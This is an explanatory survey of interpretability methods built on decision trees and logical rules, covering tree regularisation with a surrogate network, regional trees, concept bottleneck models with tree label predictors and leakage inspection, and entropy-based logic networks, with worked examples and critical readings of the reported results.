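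Language models can now edit an ordinary classifier's weights directly. In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Ropinski and Kranz gave language models requests such as moving one bird species to another class or correcting a common confusion. The language models could inspect the classifier's activations, change its weights and test the result on a few example images, but could not use gradient descent. Ropinski and Kranz scored each edit on new images as the share of targeted images that changed as requested minus the share of other images that the edit disturbed.

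On ordinary networks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.63 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.60. Training the classifier in advance on simulated edits raised these scores to 0.74 and 0.72. With or without this training, editing lowered overall test accuracy by 3 to 4 points. The requests often involved more than deleting one misleading concept, so the figures do not show that named concepts make edits safer. Named concepts do make edits easier to review. A typical edit by Claude Opus 5.5 changed the weights of 11 to 64 features, none of which had a name that a birdwatcher could check.

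## Training networks that a small decision tree can imitate

A trained model is hard to edit if it has no short description. A decision tree fitted to an ordinary network is usually either small but often wrong about the network's output, or faithful but too large to follow. Tree regularisation penalises networks during training if imitating them takes a large tree. This can work because many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well, and some may be much easier to describe than others.

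In the original version from 2017, Wu and colleagues compute the penalty for a network with parameters θ in four steps:

1. Run the network on a fixed set of training inputs and round each output probability to 0 or 1.
2. Fit a decision tree to these 0s and 1s instead of the true labels.
3. Prune the tree by removing any branch whose removal lowers the error on separate validation inputs.
4. Count the tests that each input goes through before it reaches a leaf. The mean of these counts is the average path length, Ω(θ).

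Training then minimises

data loss + λ × Ω(θ).

The two-test tree takes a sparrow's concepts as input and checks the chest first, then the eyebrow only if the chest is striped. If six of ten sparrows have plain chests, six need one test and four need two, so Ω = (6 × 1 + 4 × 2) / 10 = 1.4. Another network whose tree needs three tests for every bird has Ω = 3. At λ = 0.1 the penalties are 0.14 and 0.30, so the second network has the lower total loss only if its data loss is lower by more than 0.16. In the experiments λ runs into the thousands, partly because the data loss is summed over all examples.

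Average path length measures how many tests it takes to follow a typical decision, not the size of the whole tree. A tree that classifies most patients in two tests but has a long branch for a few unusual ones still gets a low Ω. In a later journal paper, Wu and colleagues also tried penalising the total number of nodes. This worked worse because, as λ increased, the networks jumped from accurate and complex to simple and inaccurate, with little in between.

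### Why a second network estimates the path length

Gradient descent needs the slope of Ω to tell which way to move the weights, but Ω has no useful slope. As with accuracy, a tiny change in a weight usually changes no label, so the tree and Ω stay the same. When a label does change, the tree can change abruptly, making Ω jump. Wu and colleagues tried search methods that need no slope, but these were either far too slow or got stuck in poor solutions that depended on the starting point.

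Their solution is a second, simpler network called the surrogate, written Ω̂. Its input is the full list of the first network's weights, and its output is an estimate of the average path length. It learns from pairs of weight settings θ_j and true path lengths by minimising

Σ (Ω(θ_j) − Ω̂(θ_j))²,

plus a small penalty on its own weights. The surrogate is smooth, so the program can compute how its output changes with each weight in θ, and Ω̂ takes the place of Ω in the training loss. Suppose that raising one weight by 0.01 raises the estimate by 0.02. The slope is then 2, and at λ = 0.1 the penalty adds 0.2 to the slope of the total loss, which pushes that weight down.

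It is hard to collect enough pairs to train the surrogate, because each training step produces only one new weight setting and even a modest network has thousands of weights. Wu and colleagues therefore sampled random weight settings and computed the true Ω for each. They also trained several unpenalised networks from new random starting points and added the weights from those runs. Old pairs become misleading as the network's weights change, so they kept only pairs from a moving window of recent epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and retrained the surrogate at intervals. They used 50 pairs for artificial tasks and 100 for real ones. A surrogate with 25 hidden units worked well, but one with 100 was very accurate for a few steps and then deteriorated.

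Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, points out that the second network could also estimate other properties of the tree for use as penalties, such as its consistency with domain knowledge. One such property is the tree edit distance to a tree that a user has corrected.

### The first experiments

The results that follow date from 2017 to 2021 and come from networks that are tiny by current standards.

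The simplest task has 500 points in a square, which a parabola divides into two classes. Wu and colleagues mislabelled some points near the curve so that a flexible network would overfit. They compared tree regularisation with penalties on the squared weights (L2) and on the absolute weights (L1). They measured prediction by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At path lengths below 5, the tree-regularised networks had higher AUCs than the L1 and L2 networks at any strength of penalty. Their boundaries consisted of horizontal and vertical lines, the only kind a decision tree can produce when each test uses a single coordinate. Strong L1 and L2 penalties flattened the curved boundary into a nearly straight line.

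The main medical task used hourly records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, with 35 vital signs and laboratory results per hour. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward, predicted five yes-or-no outcomes. At path lengths between 2 and 10, tree regularisation gave an AUC 0.05 to 0.1 higher than the L1 and L2 penalties did. The table shows two of the outcomes. The path lengths are averages per outcome, calculated from totals over all five.

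| Model | Path length | AUC, death in hospital | AUC, ventilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units, no tree penalty | 18.8 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 100 units, λ = 70 | 12.2 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 100 units, λ = 2,000 | 9.6 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 100 units, λ = 5,000 | 5.2 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 100 units, λ = 8,000 | 2.7 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Decision tree trained on true labels | 15.2 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 5 units, no tree penalty | 9.1 | 0.74 | 0.88 |

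A moderate penalty shortened the paths by a third without reducing accuracy. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy, and with the strongest, the network did no better than chance.

The last row weakens the case for the method. A plain network with 5 units instead of 100 had slightly shorter paths than the large network at λ = 2,000, and a higher AUC on all five outcomes. On the speech task, a plain five-unit network likewise had an AUC of 0.945 at a path length of 49, compared with 0.930 at 56 for a penalised network of 75 units. The main gains are relative to L1 and L2 penalties on large networks, and a smaller network would have been a tougher comparison. Still, a smaller network cannot always replace the penalty. A plain sepsis network with a single unit did worse than chance on two outcomes, and on the HIV task the plain five-unit network was mostly less accurate than a large penalised network,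 which also had somewhat shorter paths.

The HIV data covered 53,236 patients, with 40 measurements for each interval of four to six months. For predicting a dangerously low count of CD4 immune cells, the AUC gains over L1 and L2 were 0.03 to 0.15 at path lengths of 10 to 15. In the speech task, a network had to identify consonants that stop the flow of air, such as "b" and "g", in recordings of 630 speakers. The gains were 0.05 to 0.1 at path lengths of 20 to 30.

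Wu and colleagues also applied the penalty to only part of a model. A hidden Markov model made a first prediction, and a tree-regularised network corrected it. The hidden Markov model sorts the time steps into a limited number of states that a person can inspect. For ventilation, this hybrid reached an AUC of 0.88 with 5.6 tests per outcome, while the network alone needed 12.2. The 5.6 tests cover only the correction, and a user still has to make sense of the 50 states behind the first prediction.

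### Fidelity, stability and cost

The trees agreed with their networks on 81 to 93 per cent of test cases, depending on the outcome. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how often the network gives its more common answer. Wu and colleagues print a tree for one sepsis outcome, which concerns the maximum dose of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and it shows that the network gave the same label to 98 per cent of the training examples. A tree with no tests, which gives every case the same label, would have agreed with the network on 98 per cent of those examples. The reported agreement for this outcome is 93 per cent, but it comes from a network half the size, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, a tree can score highly without capturing much of the network's behaviour.

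Wu and colleagues also checked whether the tree stays the same across training runs, since an explanation that changes with every run would be hard to trust. On an artificial task with a known rule, they trained ten networks from different random starting points with a strong penalty. Seven gave exactly the same three-test tree, which matched the rule. Two others added a couple of tests to the same three. The researchers describe the last tree as a close variant too, but as the journal paper prints it, it shares only one tested feature with the common tree, and two of its four features are pure noise. For sepsis, they report nearly identical trees across runs but give no count.

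They say the penalty less than doubles training time. This is true for speech, where an epoch took 3,977 seconds with the penalty and 2,116 without it, but not for sepsis, where it took 2,015 and 822. The times with the penalty include training the surrogate, which happens only once every 25 epochs, so the average for speech is 2,191 seconds per epoch, barely more than without the penalty.

A specialist in sepsis treatment read two of the trees. The tree for mechanical ventilation made sense to him because its tests on oxygen, carbon dioxide and breathing rate all concern breathing. The tree for death in hospital surprised him because it predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for some who had it. This led to hypotheses about missing variables that might have affected the training. A list of important features would be unlikely to prompt such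 hypotheses. But fidelity was lowest for this outcome, at 0.81, so some of the odd branches may come from the tree's imperfect imitation of the network rather than from the network itself.

### A separate tree for each group of patients

A single small tree may be too crude for all patients. In *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019), experts divide the inputs into regions beforehand, such as patients with mild, moderate and severe organ failure, and the program fits a separate tree in each region.

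Adding up the path lengths of the regions turned out to be a poor penalty. Suppose one region has a path length of 1 and another has 5. Cutting the first to 0, which means giving every patient in it the same label, saves as much as cutting the second to 4. In the experiments, some regions did collapse in this way while others stayed complex. The regional method therefore penalises only the most complex region:

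Ω_regional(θ) = max over regions r of Ω_r(θ).

Two regions could then alternate as the most complex, so training took about nine times as many epochs as with other penalties. Wu and colleagues solved this with sparsemax, a function that spreads the penalty over only the few most complex regions. It subtracts a threshold from every path length, sets negative results to zero, and chooses the threshold so that the resulting weights sum to 1. For path lengths of 5, 4.6 and 2, the threshold is 4.3 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

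On an artificial task with five regions, an unpenalised network classified 83.0 per cent of test points correctly, with an average path length of 17.9. A single-tree penalty raised accuracy to 84.5 per cent and cut the path length to 6.3, while the regional penalty raised accuracy to 93.1 per cent and cut the path length to 8.2. The regional penalty also gave the best results at short path lengths on four public datasets and on the sepsis and HIV data. Fidelity was between 0.88 and 0.91.

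The resulting trees can be very small. For the patients with the most severe organ failure, the ventilation tree tests only whether the patient's score on a consciousness scale is below about 13. For the least severe group, it tests oxygen levels instead. An intensive-care specialist said the regions matched how he already thought about patients, and he suggested new regions. An HIV specialist compared a tree from the regularised network with an ordinary tree trained on the same high-risk group. He preferred the first because it used more of the virus's genetic information. Each of these is one person's opinion, and neither specialist had to predict what the network would do.

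The regional paper is also more candid about reliability than the first one. Wu and colleagues report that even a single surrogate was very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and that repeated runs often ended in different solutions. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim of stable trees. They made three changes:

- They created extra training pairs by mixing recent weight settings in random proportions, which reduced the surrogate's mean squared error from 0.069 to 0.015.
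- They fixed the random choices in the tree-growing program, so that the same network always gives the same tree. In a separate comparison, this reduced the error from 0.116 to 0.024.
- They pruned every tree more thoroughly, removing branches that make no difference to its performance on held-out data.

According to the journal paper, the earlier remedies of random restarts and randomly sampled weights added more noise than information in the regional setting.

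### Trees for images

All of these inputs were measurements that a doctor or speech scientist can name. In an image, a test such as "pixel 5,012 is brighter than 0.4" means nothing to a birdwatcher. In the journal paper, Wu and colleagues therefore divided each image into a grid of 2 by 2 boxes, then 4 by 4, and so on, and gave the tree the average brightness of every box, while the network still received the pixels.

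The experiments on tree regularisation used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. On both, an unpenalised network was more than 10 percentage points more accurate than a decision tree. At short and medium path lengths, the tree-regularised networks were the most accurate, especially on FashionMNIST. L1 and L2 penalties had almost no effect until they were strong enough to reduce the network's accuracy to chance. With a stronger tree penalty, the tree used fewer boxes in the image, often on curves of a digit or parts of a garment. Some boxes were on blank areas, which can help to distinguish a 7 from a 9.

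A box is easier to locate than a pixel, but its brightness still doesn't explain why an image belongs to a class. Boxes work for these digits and garments because they are centred and similar in size. A sparrow's chest may be anywhere in a photograph, so no fixed box corresponds to it. Wu and colleagues accept that dividing richer images into boxes will probably not be enough, and they call for better features. Concepts are an obvious candidate because each test in a tree over concepts refers to a named concept.

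### Is the tree an explanation of the network?

With a fidelity of 85 to 90 per cent, the tree disagrees with the network on one input in seven to ten. In the discussion of *One way to think about ML transparency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a commenter asked what happens if something goes wrong on one of these inputs, and the post's author had no good answer. Wu and colleagues give a partial answer in the journal paper. They do not want perfect agreement, because the network would then add nothing to the tree. A user can also run both on any new patient, and a disagreement shows that the tree does not explain this prediction and that more caution is needed.

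This is better than relying on an overall fidelity score. But the tree and the network probably disagree on difficult patients, for whom a doctor would most want an explanation. Rudin's objection also still applies. A tree and a network may reach the same label from different evidence, because the penalty doesn't make the network calculate its answer the way the tree does.

Other comments on the post asked why anyone would keep the network if the tree is good enough. The main reason is accuracy, since the networks usually reached higher AUCs than trees trained directly on the data at the same path length. On the sepsis data, trees that imitated regularised networks also predicted vasopressor use better than ordinary trees with similar path lengths, especially at medium lengths. Someone who wants a fully readable model could therefore train the network, extract the tree and discard the network.

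The extracted tree may not be the best one. Finding an optimal decision tree is NP-complete (*Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction*, 2025), so no known method does it quickly in every case. Practical programs choose one test at a time and can miss a smaller tree, so Ω may overstate a network's complexity. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* proposes giving the network's outputs to exact solvers, which could find the best trade-off between fidelity and size. That would be far too slow to repeat throughout training, but an engineer could do it once at the end.

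A tree can also be too large to understand. Another commenter on the LessWrong post argued that complex tasks such as image classification will always need large trees, and that these are no clearer than networks. The 2017 paper called path lengths of up to 25 small enough to work through by hand. The journal paper is stricter, saying that a person may manage a path length of 10 but that anything beyond 20 is extremely hard or impossible to follow. The speech results fail by that standard, because the penalty could only reduce the path length from 60 to about 30 before accuracy suffered too much. Even a tree in which every input takes exactly ten tests can have 1,024 leaves, so a doctor could check one patient's path but could not hold the whole tree in mind.

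A comment on *Transparency trichotomy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes the more general point that path length is only a proxy for how understandable a network is, and that training on a proxy tends to exploit its flaws. This could happen in two ways. First, the program computes Ω on a fixed set of inputs, so a network can be simple on those and complicated elsewhere. Second, gradient descent lowers the surrogate's estimate of path length, which may fall while the true path length does not. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no theoretical guarantee, but reply that frequent retraining corrects the surrogate soon after it goes wrong. This addresses only the second problem.

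### Tasks that suit trees badly

Some simple rules need large trees. Suppose a patient is at risk when one measurement exceeds another. On a plot of the two measurements, the boundary is a diagonal line. An ordinary tree tests one measurement at a time, so it can only approximate the line with a staircase, and a closer approximation needs more tests. Penalising path length therefore pushes the network away from this rule, even though a person could state it in one sentence.

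The loss of accuracy can be severe. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026), an ordinary decision tree classified 56 to 58 per cent of cases correctly on a task with curved boundaries, compared with about 98 per cent for a neural network. A "soft" tree, whose tests can combine several measurements and send an input partly down both branches, was nearly as accurate as the network, but it had more than 400 parameters and was hardly easier to read. These results suggest that a network might lose much of its accuracy on such a task if a strong penalty forced it to behave like a small tree, although the experiment did not involve tree regularisation.

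Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, analyses the mismatch mathematically for networks with a single hidden layer. Kumar measures complexity by Radon total variation, which is roughly how sharply a network's output bends. A tree's output jumps from 0 to 1 at each boundary, and Kumar proves that this makes its complexity infinite. However, for a box-shaped region, applying a threshold to a smooth score of finite complexity can give exactly the same labels. A network can therefore match all of a tree's yes-or-no decisions while its scores are quite different from the tree's. Since tree regularisation rounds the network's outputs before fitting the tree, a good match is little evidence about the network's probabilities. The tree alone would not be enough for a doctor who acts differently on a 51 per cent risk than on a 99 per cent risk.

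### Scaling to larger networks

The surrogate is the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks. Wu and colleagues' description of it as much smaller than the main network is true only of its hidden units, because each hidden unit in its first layer needs one weight for every weight of the main network. The sepsis network with 100 units had 41,400 weights, so a surrogate with 25 hidden units has more than a million, which are trained on about a hundred pairs at a time. The same design would need 1.55 billion weights for AlexNet, which has 62 million.

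Wu and colleagues reply that their extra training pairs make the method work for networks with hundreds of units, which is enough for many medical tasks. That is a fair defence for networks trained on tables of vital signs, but not for the image networks in most concept bottleneck models. There appears to be no published test of tree regularisation on larger models from 2025 or 2026. Kumar's experiments, the closest recent work, use small networks and artificial data, and do not test the penalty itself.

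## Decision trees and logical rules built on concepts

A concept layer gives a decision tree inputs that have names, unlike pixels. The tree in turn makes label predictions easier to follow, because it tests only some of the concepts to reach a label. A linear label predictor for 200 bird species and 112 concepts, by contrast, has 22,400 weights, and every concept can affect every score.

### The path-length penalty on the label predictor alone

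Wu and colleagues fitted their trees to a network's inputs and its rounded outputs. For the label predictor f, the true concept values c of the training photographs can take the place of the inputs, and the labels that f gives them the place of the outputs. Each test in the tree then concerns one named concept. With independent training, the engineer trains f by minimising

L_Y(f(c), y) + λ × Ω̂(θ_f),

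where θ_f stands for the parameters of f and Ω̂ is the surrogate network's estimate of the average path length Ω.

This loss does not include the parameters of the concept encoder g, so the penalty cannot lower concept accuracy. The penalty also takes much less compute, because the surrogate needs only one input for each parameter of f, regardless of the size of the image network inside g. For the linear bird model, a surrogate with 25 hidden units would have about 565,000 weights in its first layer, roughly half as many as for the sepsis network.

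To see what the penalty does, take the sparrows again, with

score for A = −3 + 2 × striped chest + 2 × warm eyebrow + w × crested head,

and suppose that all eight combinations of hard concepts are equally common. For any w between −1 and 1, the label is A exactly when the chest is striped and the eyebrow is warm. The tree tests the chest first, and Ω = 1.5. At w = 1.5, any two of the three features are enough for an A. The tree then needs the crest whenever the first two tests disagree, and Ω = 2.5. With λ = 0.1 the second model pays 0.1 more, so training should prefer it only if the crest lowers the data loss by more than that.

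Unlike a penalty on the size of the weights, this penalty is the same whether w is 0 or 0.9, because the tree is the same. This is harmless with hard concepts, but with soft ones and w = 0.9, a bird with 0.7 for both chest and eyebrow has a score of −0.2 without a crest and 0.7 with one. The crest then decides the label, although it does not appear in the tree. The tree could also use soft values, but its tests would then be thresholds such as "striped chest above 0.62", which are harder to check and can exploit leakage.

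In joint training, the concept values change whenever g does, so Ω also depends on g's parameters, and the surrogate would need millions of inputs. An engineer could avoid this by treating the concept values as fixed when computing the gradient of the penalty. Path length also has a lower limit, because a yes-or-no test can at best halve the candidates. Telling apart 200 equally common species therefore takes at least log₂ 200, or about 7.6, tests on average. A penalty strong enough to push Ω below that would make f stop predicting some species.

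Nobody appears to have published a test of this combination. In related work, *Learning Predictive Checklists with Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2024) proposes three penalties for trees whose tests are learned concepts. Two reward even splits, and the third penalises pairs of concepts that carry the same signal. These penalties favour balanced trees, which are not necessarily short.

### A tree as the label predictor

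The simpler option is to make f a tree from the start. The tree then shows exactly how f derives the label from the concepts, with a fidelity of 1 on every possible input, not only on a test set. It does not explain g, however. If g classifies a shadow as stripes, the bird ends up in the wrong leaf, and the tree cannot show why g made that error.

*ConceptTree* (2026) uses this design to choose a robot's next skill. An image network with fixed weights feeds a concept layer, and an ordinary decision tree picks the skill from the concept values. One version also gives the tree the concept values from the previous skill. Training the concept layer and the tree takes less than two minutes per task on a workstation with one graphics card.

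A tree over hard concepts is stuck when the concept set is incomplete. Two species with the same concept values must share a leaf. Soft values could separate them, but a tree grown on soft values from the root may have quite different tests, so comparing the two trees does not reveal where leakage came in. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, solve this with a mixed model, MCBM. Parbhoo also worked on the later tree-regularisation papers, but MCBM uses no path-length penalty. It works as follows:

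1. Train g on the concepts and, separately, grow a tree on the true concept values, with a minimum number of training examples per leaf.
2. For each leaf, take the training examples that reach it. Replace the 0s and 1s of the concepts on its path with g's probabilities, after calibrating them, and leave the other concepts hard.
3. Try to grow a sub-tree from that leaf with the same minimum leaf size. The hard values offered no further split, so any new split must come from the probabilities.
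4. Attach the sub-trees to the original tree.

The information gain of a new split then serves as an estimate of leakage. For a leaf s that splits into s₁ and s₂, it is

H(y in s) − [|s₁|/|s| × H(y in s₁) + |s₂|/|s| × H(y in s₂)].

Suppose a leaf holds five birds of species A and five of species B, so its entropy is 1 bit. Splitting the birds by whether their striped-chest probability exceeds 0.8 produces one group with four As and one B, and another with one A and four Bs. Each group has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so the information gain is about 0.28 bits.

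With so few birds, this could easily be luck. Even if the probabilities had nothing to do with the species, dividing the ten birds into two equal groups would give a split at least this uneven about one time in five, and the program tries many cuts, which makes finding such a split more likely. Ragkousis and Parbhoo guarded against chance splits by requiring at least 150 examples per leaf for handwritten digits and 30 for intensive-care patients. For the birds, the minimum was a single photograph, so some of the measured leakage may be due to chance.

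In one leaf of the bird tree, the available concepts could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The sub-tree separated them by testing whether the probability of a solid breast pattern was below 0.7. Red-headed woodpeckers have a plain white breast, while red-bellied ones in the photographs often show orange dots. A user can judge from such a rule whether the extra information makes sense, which is impossible when leakage is spread over a whole layer of weights.

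The experiments used incomplete concept sets: shape measurements for the digits, 45 of the 112 concepts for the birds, and the severity of failure in six organ systems for predicting patients' survival. The table gives label accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Digits | Birds | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree on hard concepts | 47.2 | 46.5 | 81.7 |
| MCBM, encoder trained on concepts only | 49.6 | 47.4 | 82.1 |
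| Tree on soft concepts throughout | 48.4 | 55.6 | 83.1 |
| MCBM, jointly trained encoder | 83.2 | 56.6 | 82.6 |
| Ordinary network | 100.0 | 84.4 | 92.7 |

With the separately trained encoder, MCBM is at most 2.4 points more accurate than the hard tree, and on the bird dataset it does much worse than a tree that can use soft values anywhere. The jointly trained encoder comes from a model with a linear label predictor, because the label loss has no useful gradient through a tree. This encoder raises label accuracy on the digit dataset by 36 points, but concept accuracy falls from 90 to 83 per cent. In one leaf of the tree for a smaller digit task, splitting on the concept probabilities gained 0.23 bits of information about the label with the separately trained encoder and 0.97 bits with the jointly trained one, so joint training had moved most of the information about the label in that leaf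 into the probabilities.

How much leakage MCBM finds also depends on the minimum leaf size. For the intensive-care patients, a minimum of 150 produced a leaky split among those with moderate kidney trouble. At 70, the hard tree could divide the same group by the state of their circulation, and the leaky split disappeared. At 30, a new leaky rule linked near-certainty of severe kidney failure to a better chance of survival. Ragkousis and Parbhoo interpret such an implausible rule as a sign of noisy concept labels. Smaller leaves also make larger trees. On the digits, reducing the minimum from 150 to 20 raised accuracy from 49.6 to 55.1 per cent but increased the number of nodes from 147 to 795. Reducing it further to 5 added 0.1 points of accuracy and increased the number of nodes to 2,455.

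### Trees that imitate the label predictor

An engineer who already has an accurate f may prefer to keep it and fit a tree to its outputs. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) describes earlier methods that do this, such as CNN2DT, which finds concepts in a trained image network and extracts a tree from its classifying layers. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) uses a sum of several small trees instead of one large one. Its method, FIGS-BD, rounds the predicted concepts to 0 or 1 and builds the trees greedily to reproduce f's scores. For the sparrows, one tree might add 2 to A's score if the chest is striped and the eyebrow warm, and subtract 1 otherwise, while a second adds 0.5 for a crest. A crested bird with a plain chest would then score −0.5.

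On the birds, the linear label predictor was right 79.8 per cent of the time and its imitation 75.9. When the test photographs had different backgrounds from the training ones, the figures were 51.8 and 47.9. For sorting news articles by topic, where f was a transformer, accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, from 89.6 to 88.8. However, with bird accuracies of 79.8 and 75.9 per cent, fidelity could be anywhere between 56 and 96 per cent.

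FIGS-BD also selects which concepts a person should check. For each input, it finds the tree path whose contribution varies most between the classes and presents the concepts on that path first. With corrections to three paths per bird, the trees overtook the linear model, which used its own order of corrections. On the photographs with changed backgrounds, correcting one path was enough to overtake it. However, a path can contain three concepts, so correcting three paths may require nine checks. The trees also receive corrections as 0s and 1s, which suit them better than the raw scores the linear model expects. Shen and colleagues attribute part of the advantage to this.

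Such trees only approximate f while f makes the decisions. If the engineer removes f and lets the trees decide, their explanation is exact, but the score on the birds drops by 3.9 points. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, offer the same choice for ordinary image networks. They replace the last layers with a tree and call the result "approximately functionally equivalent" if its predictions are almost the same on training and test data. They don't require the predictions to match on every input, because real images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible inputs. Their trees often have just one leaf per class, and the decision paths are short. But each test weighs the activity of several unnamed neurons, and a person still has to work out what each neuron responds to.

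### Splitting the concept layer into a tree

*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) distributes concepts over a tree built by clustering the classes' average CLIP embeddings. Each branching point has its own short list of concepts, written by a language model. The program scores the photograph against these concepts, multiplies the scores by local weights, and applies a softmax to get branch probabilities. The probability of a class is the product of the branch probabilities along its path, times a learned correction. For example, if the first branching point gives songbirds 0.9 and the next gives sparrow A 0.6, sparrow A gets 0.54 before the correction. The soft branches are differentiable, so gradient descent can train all the weights together.

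The tree is meant to keep irrelevant concepts out of a decision. On a dataset of ten everyday classes, a flat concept model used "side doors" as evidence about a cat. The tree puts vehicle concepts on a branch that a cat should not reach. It used an average of 7 concepts per class, compared with 58 for the flat model, and was slightly more accurate, at 91.6 per cent against 90.9. On the bird dataset, it used 109 instead of 358 and was 65.7 per cent accurate against 65.1.

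Wang and Paschke then replaced the concepts with random phrases from a dictionary. The flat model still classified 89.2 per cent of the everyday images correctly, compared with 76.5 per cent for the tree, so the flat model's accuracy depended little on what the concepts meant. The difference almost vanished when they gave every branching point as many random phrases as the flat model had in total. The tree's protection against random phrases working as concepts therefore comes from having few concepts at each point. This protection is also weaker on the birds, where the tree reached 47.1 per cent with random phrases, more than two thirds of its accuracy with real concepts.

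In these experiments the tree had four branching points for 200 bird species, with about 100 concepts at each, so it is not small in the sense of the path-length penalty either. A birdwatcher has few steps to follow, but each requires adding up dozens of weighted scores. Some scores are also wrong, as when the model found "orange streaks" on a belted kingfisher that had none.

### Taking concepts from a tree's leaves

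Tables of clinical measurements rarely come with concept labels. *Tree of Concepts* (Cho, Li and colleagues, 2026) gets them from a decision tree, which is grown on early data to a depth of at most four tests and then frozen. Each leaf becomes a concept, defined by the tests on its path, such as "over 60 with a blood pressure above 140". A network learns to predict the leaf from the measurements, and a linear layer turns the leaf probabilities into a label. As new groups of patients arrive, the network and the linear layer keep training, partly on stored old cases, while the concept definitions stay the same.

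The test was whether a model could learn from each new group without getting worse on earlier ones. On intensive-care records ordered by admission year, the method had an AUC of 0.78 for earlier groups and 0.82 for the current one. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many trees, reached 0.76 and 0.81 with the same stored cases, and a single decision tree reached 0.61 and 0.71. The lead over XGBoost is about the size of the standard errors. Growing a new tree for every group worked worse than keeping the old one. On a small heart-disease dataset, the AUC for earlier groups fell from 0.80 to 0.73. But that dataset has only 180 training patients and each leaf must have at least 50, so there can be at most three concepts.

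The network's most probable leaf matched the tree's in 81 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. In the other cases, the patient does not satisfy the rule that the model ranks first, although running the tree would give the right leaf. Cho and colleagues report that performance differs little between predicted and true leaves. If so, finding the leaf with the tree and updating only the linear layer would perform nearly as well, and the rules would always be true of the patient. No clinicians took part in the study, so it is unknown whether they would find the leaves meaningful.

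### Networks that produce logical rules

*Logic Explained Networks* (2021) describes a family of networks that take concept values as input and output logical formulas along with their predictions. The best-known version is the entropy network, which Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*. Its label predictor can have several layers, but a penalty makes it rely on few concepts.

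For each class, the program adds up the absolute weights that leave concept j, giving γ_j. A softmax over γ_j/τ, where the engineer sets τ, turns these sums into shares α_j that add up to 1. The loss is

label loss + λ × Σ H(α), with H(α) = −Σ α_j ln α_j,

where the first sum runs over the classes. Suppose γ is 3 for the striped chest, 3 for the warm eyebrow and 0.5 for the crest, with τ = 1. The shares are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04, and the entropy is 0.83, compared with 1.10 if all three concepts mattered equally. The network then divides the shares by the largest one, which gives 1, 1 and 0.08, and multiplies each concept value by the result. The crest therefore has almost no effect.

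To extract a rule, the program drops concepts whose rescaled share is below 0.5, rounds the remaining values to 0 or 1, and lists the combinations for which the network predicts the class. It writes each combination as a conjunction, such as "striped chest and warm eyebrow", and joins the most common conjunctions with "or" until accuracy on validation data stops improving. The table compares the network with decision trees of limited depth. Rule length is the number of terms in the formula for a class, and the other figures are percentages.

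| Task | Accuracy, entropy network | Accuracy, tree | Rule length, entropy network | Rule length, tree | Fidelity, entropy network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival in intensive care | 79.1 | 77.5 | 3.5 | 66.6 | 79.1 |
| Electoral democracy or not | 94.5 | 85.6 | 3.1 | 30.2 | 90.9 |
| Odd or even digit | 99.8 | 99.8 | 50.0 | 47.5 | 99.6 |
| Bird species | 93.0 | 81.6 | 3.7 | 45.9 | 99.9 |

The entropy network is as accurate as an ordinary one, and three of the four sets of rules are very short. Comparing lengths puts the trees at a disadvantage, because writing a tree as a formula repeats the tests that its paths share. On the two tasks about patients and democracies, no path had more than five tests, so a single decision is easy to follow even when the full formula is long. The trees also have a fidelity of 100 per cent by construction. For the intensive-care patients, the network's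 predictions differed from its rules' predictions about a fifth of the time, and the rules alone had a slightly lower F1 score than the tree (0.67 against 0.69).

Fidelity fell much further when Ragkousis and Parbhoo tested entropy networks on their incomplete concept sets, to 78 per cent on the digits, 56 on the intensive-care data and 47 on the birds. The bird network had an accuracy of 65 per cent, but its rules reached only 42 per cent, less than the 56 per cent of a plain tree on the same soft concepts. With concepts missing, the rules for several species can fit the same bird. The network separates those species using differences in the concept probabilities, but rounding the probabilities removes those differences. The near-perfect fidelity in the table therefore depends on a concept set that almost determines the species.

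### A separate rule for each input

The Deep Concept Reasoner, introduced in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023), avoids the problem of fidelity for single predictions by computing the label from the rule. It starts from concept embeddings, which give every concept a vector as well as a probability. For each class, one small network uses the vector to determine whether the concept should appear as it is or negated, and another determines whether it is relevant. The model then applies the resulting rule to the probabilities, using 1 − p for "not" and the minimum for "and".

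Suppose a photograph scores 0.9 for the striped chest, 0.8 for the warm eyebrow and 0.3 for the crest. If the networks produce the rule "striped chest and warm eyebrow" for A, the result is 0.8, the smaller of the two scores. If the rule also includes "no crest", which scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, the result falls to 0.7.

On a task of adding two handwritten digits, the reasoner was 97.4 per cent accurate without being given the rules of addition or labels for the digits. Four systems that were given the rules scored between 97.2 and 98.0 per cent. The reasoner also recovered correct rules, for instance that a sum of 17 means one digit is 9 and the other is 8. On harder tasks, its AUC was up to 25 per cent higher than that of other interpretable models.

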